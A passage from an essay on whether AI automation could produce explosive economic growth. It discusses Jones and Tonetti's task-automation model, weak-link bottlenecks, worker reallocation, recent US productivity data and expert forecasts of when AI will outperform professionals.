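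Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment. They assumed that machines tend to take over the tasks with the highest labour costs first. On this basis, they estimated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Apart from gains due to better education, people hardly improved at all.

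So automation helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. For example, yearly improvements to combine harvesters add less and less to an economy in which clerks still do all the accounts by hand.

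The 87% figure depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the figure to 57%, which is still a large share. But if machines took over tasks at only half the rate the chatbot reported, their advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the result nearly disappears. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. In their published instructions for the car industry, they also tell the chatbot to consider how many farms have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture instructions. That mistake probably did little harm, but the answers need an independent check.

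### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

The first set continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth, a gain few people would notice over several decades.

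The second set makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines' advantage over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the roughly 40 years it takes to reach infinite growth are more informative than the date.

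In the first simulation, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, though this takes well over a century. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. The two paths are almost the same for the next 75 years.

The exact dates don't deserve much weight. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti estimated machines' advantage at 5 points a year and the delay before an explosion at about 75 years. By the end of March, the estimated advantage had fallen to 3.6 points a year, and the paper still carries a warning that its numbers may change.

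### Where do the freed workers go?

The simple formula for the gain doesn't account for workers changing jobs. In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder says that people whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. He therefore expects output to grow 20-fold even if people still do one task in 20.

Suppose 100 workers are split equally among 20 tasks. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. All 100 workers can now do the last task, instead of five, so 20 times as much of it gets done. Output rises 20-fold even if the other tasks can't substitute for it at all. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output rises 72-fold, compared with 3.6-fold if the other 95 workers had stopped working.

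Something similar can happen within a single job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the American think tank EIG gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

The 72-fold gain is a best case. A programmer can't become an electrician in a week, and 20 times as many electricians would need 20 times as many tools and vans. Some tasks, such as a negotiation between two company heads, also gain little from extra people.

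Moving workers doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti either, because their full model already includes it. Growth in their first simulation stays slow because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

### How fast would the remaining tasks have to disappear?

Their model gives a simple way to compare the two sides. Let x be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If machines keep up with the demand for the tasks they already do, automation adds x ÷ (1−σ) to yearly growth, or about 1.43 times x when the elasticity is 0.3. (All these rates are continuous, so growth of 69% doubles output in a year.)

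| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time until half of them are left | Growth this adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in US business since 1950 | 41 years | 2.4% |
| 4.2%, as in the computer industry since 1987 | 17 years | 6% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| 49% | 1.4 years | 70% |

The third row matches Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30% growth, and the last is close to Binder's economy that doubles every year. So with the same model and the same low elasticity, growth could be 2% or 70%. To get from the first row to the third, machines would have to take over the remaining work about 12 times as fast as they have since 1950.

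Davidson and colleagues answer the objection the same way. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The automation of AI research may already be that fast. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that still needed close human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in five months of 2026. That is a rate of about 70% a year, faster than the rate in the last row of the table. But this work suits AI unusually well, and people still supervised the part that no longer needed their close involvement.

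Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the same race inside AI research, with compute and the number of human researchers fixed. AI has to both become capable of a larger share of research tasks and get more done with each unit of compute. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the limit, and if only its capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

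In this model AI never takes over every task, but research can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, each halving of that share raises the ceiling on research about sixfold, because human researchers concentrate on fewer tasks.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share is shrinking. He calculates a return like r for each of the two improvements, and both have to exceed 1. The return is 3.45 for AI's range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for its efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Research accelerated in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Slow gains in efficiency therefore look more likely than weak links to stop an intelligence explosion in software. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the model leaves out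 the compute that experiments need.

### Does the past set the pace?

The 1.7% in the first row describes the past, if the chatbot reported it correctly, and AI might not follow the same pattern. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts.

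Coey's most important criticism is that the model assumes research improves machines at the same rate for every task, when companies can direct research at whatever holds them back most. They have good reason to do so. As machine work becomes cheaper, the remaining human tasks take a growing share of all income, so anyone who automates one of them earns more. This seems right, although money doesn't always solve the problem, as the slow progress in construction shows.

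The model also treats AI as ordinary equipment rather than as digital workers, although a company can run thousands of copies of an AI programmer at once. And it assumes that each task is done either by a machine or by a person, never by both together. But AI could speed up even the tasks that people keep, for example by helping nurses and electricians work faster. Coey admits that it is much easier to list such changes than to build a model that includes them.

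Robots with general skills would break the historical pattern more sharply. Machines have mostly taken over work a few tasks at a time, because jobs like harvesting wheat and welding each needed a different machine. A single robot design that could learn any manual job would take over thousands of tasks at once. The elasticity would then matter much less, since people would no longer be doing the slow tasks. Today's robots are well short of this and still struggle to load a dishwasher.

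### Weak links that a factory doesn't need

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people might keep doing for decades: calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

Most of these would limit the growth of GDP much more than the growth of industry. GDP covers everything people pay for, so if families insist on human teachers, measured growth will slow as teaching takes up more of their spending. But a chip factory can double its output without a kindergarten, at least for the first few years. It also doesn't need old houses to be rewired, because robots could work in new buildings designed for them. GDP could therefore grow modestly while the output of machines and chips grew explosively.

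The weak links that matter for steps 3 and 4 are in the supply chain for machines, power and chips. The business deal may be one of them, since somebody has to agree to sell the turbines. Others, such as tests that take years or a queue for a grid connection, have little to do with human labour. Automating every job would not remove these, and Jones and Tonetti's count of tasks doesn't measure them.

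### What the productivity figures show

If AI were already removing weak links across the economy, productivity should be rising faster. So far there is little sign of this in the United States.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the data centre boom to estimate AI's effect on American output so far. By his estimate, building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports.

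These figures measure spending, not productivity. In Furman's calculation, the data centres would have raised GDP just as much even if nobody had found a use for them. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The boom hasn't spread to the rest of industry. Spending on building factories fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs.

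Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the change came before generative AI could explain it. They still consider large and lasting effects from AI likely.

The pickup in productivity growth may also be partly an illusion. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard businesses work their existing staff and equipment. That measure grew by only 0.07%. One year of such data is noisy, so this is weak evidence that AI had no effect, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

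One reason is that most companies still use AI lightly. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the measured gains, much as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their own speed.

None of this favors either side, because neither expected a large effect by now. On the weak-link view, unlimited free software would bring a one-off gain of 1 or 2%, which would be hard to see if it arrived over several years. Most forecasters who expect an explosion think it will affect the wider economy only after AI can do whole jobs. A few years of productivity growth at 5% would be hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's slower future. Continued growth at 2% would count against the forecasters who expect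 an explosion only if AI had been able to do most jobs for some time.

### When do forecasters expect the last desk jobs to go?

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts for a milestone close to the disappearance of the last weak links in office work. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

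The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. For the experts, that implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. They were also very unsure about the timing, putting a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

A lot of automation could happen before that date, since AI might do most office work long before it beats nearly everyone in every occupation. But high running costs could delay automation, since few companies would replace a worker with an AI that costs five times as much. That delay should be short if running costs keep falling as fast as they have.

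The milestone also leaves out physical work. In the table of gains, unlimited remote work made the economy only 1.2 to 1.5 times as large at the two lower elasticities. The gain would be larger if office workers moved into other jobs, and far larger if the same AI could operate robots.

Forecasts like these have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

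The worst forecast was also about mathematics. In December 2024, the median date that more than 1,000 AI researchers gave for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd judges that it took less than two years. Progress also surprised the institute's own panel, though by less. Its experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

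This record is a good reason to expect the milestone before 2050, though it doesn't show how much earlier. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and graded his own, but that can't explain gaps as large as the ones in mathematics. However, he found that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

That exception fits the weak-link argument. Forecasters were too cautious about mathematics, programming and AI companies' revenue, where progress depends mostly on the tasks that are easiest to automate. Their errors are much weaker evidence of how long people will go on wiring buildings or caring for patients. But robots' quick, if unreliable, progress on Holson's household challenges is one hint that forecasts of physical work may be too cautious as well.
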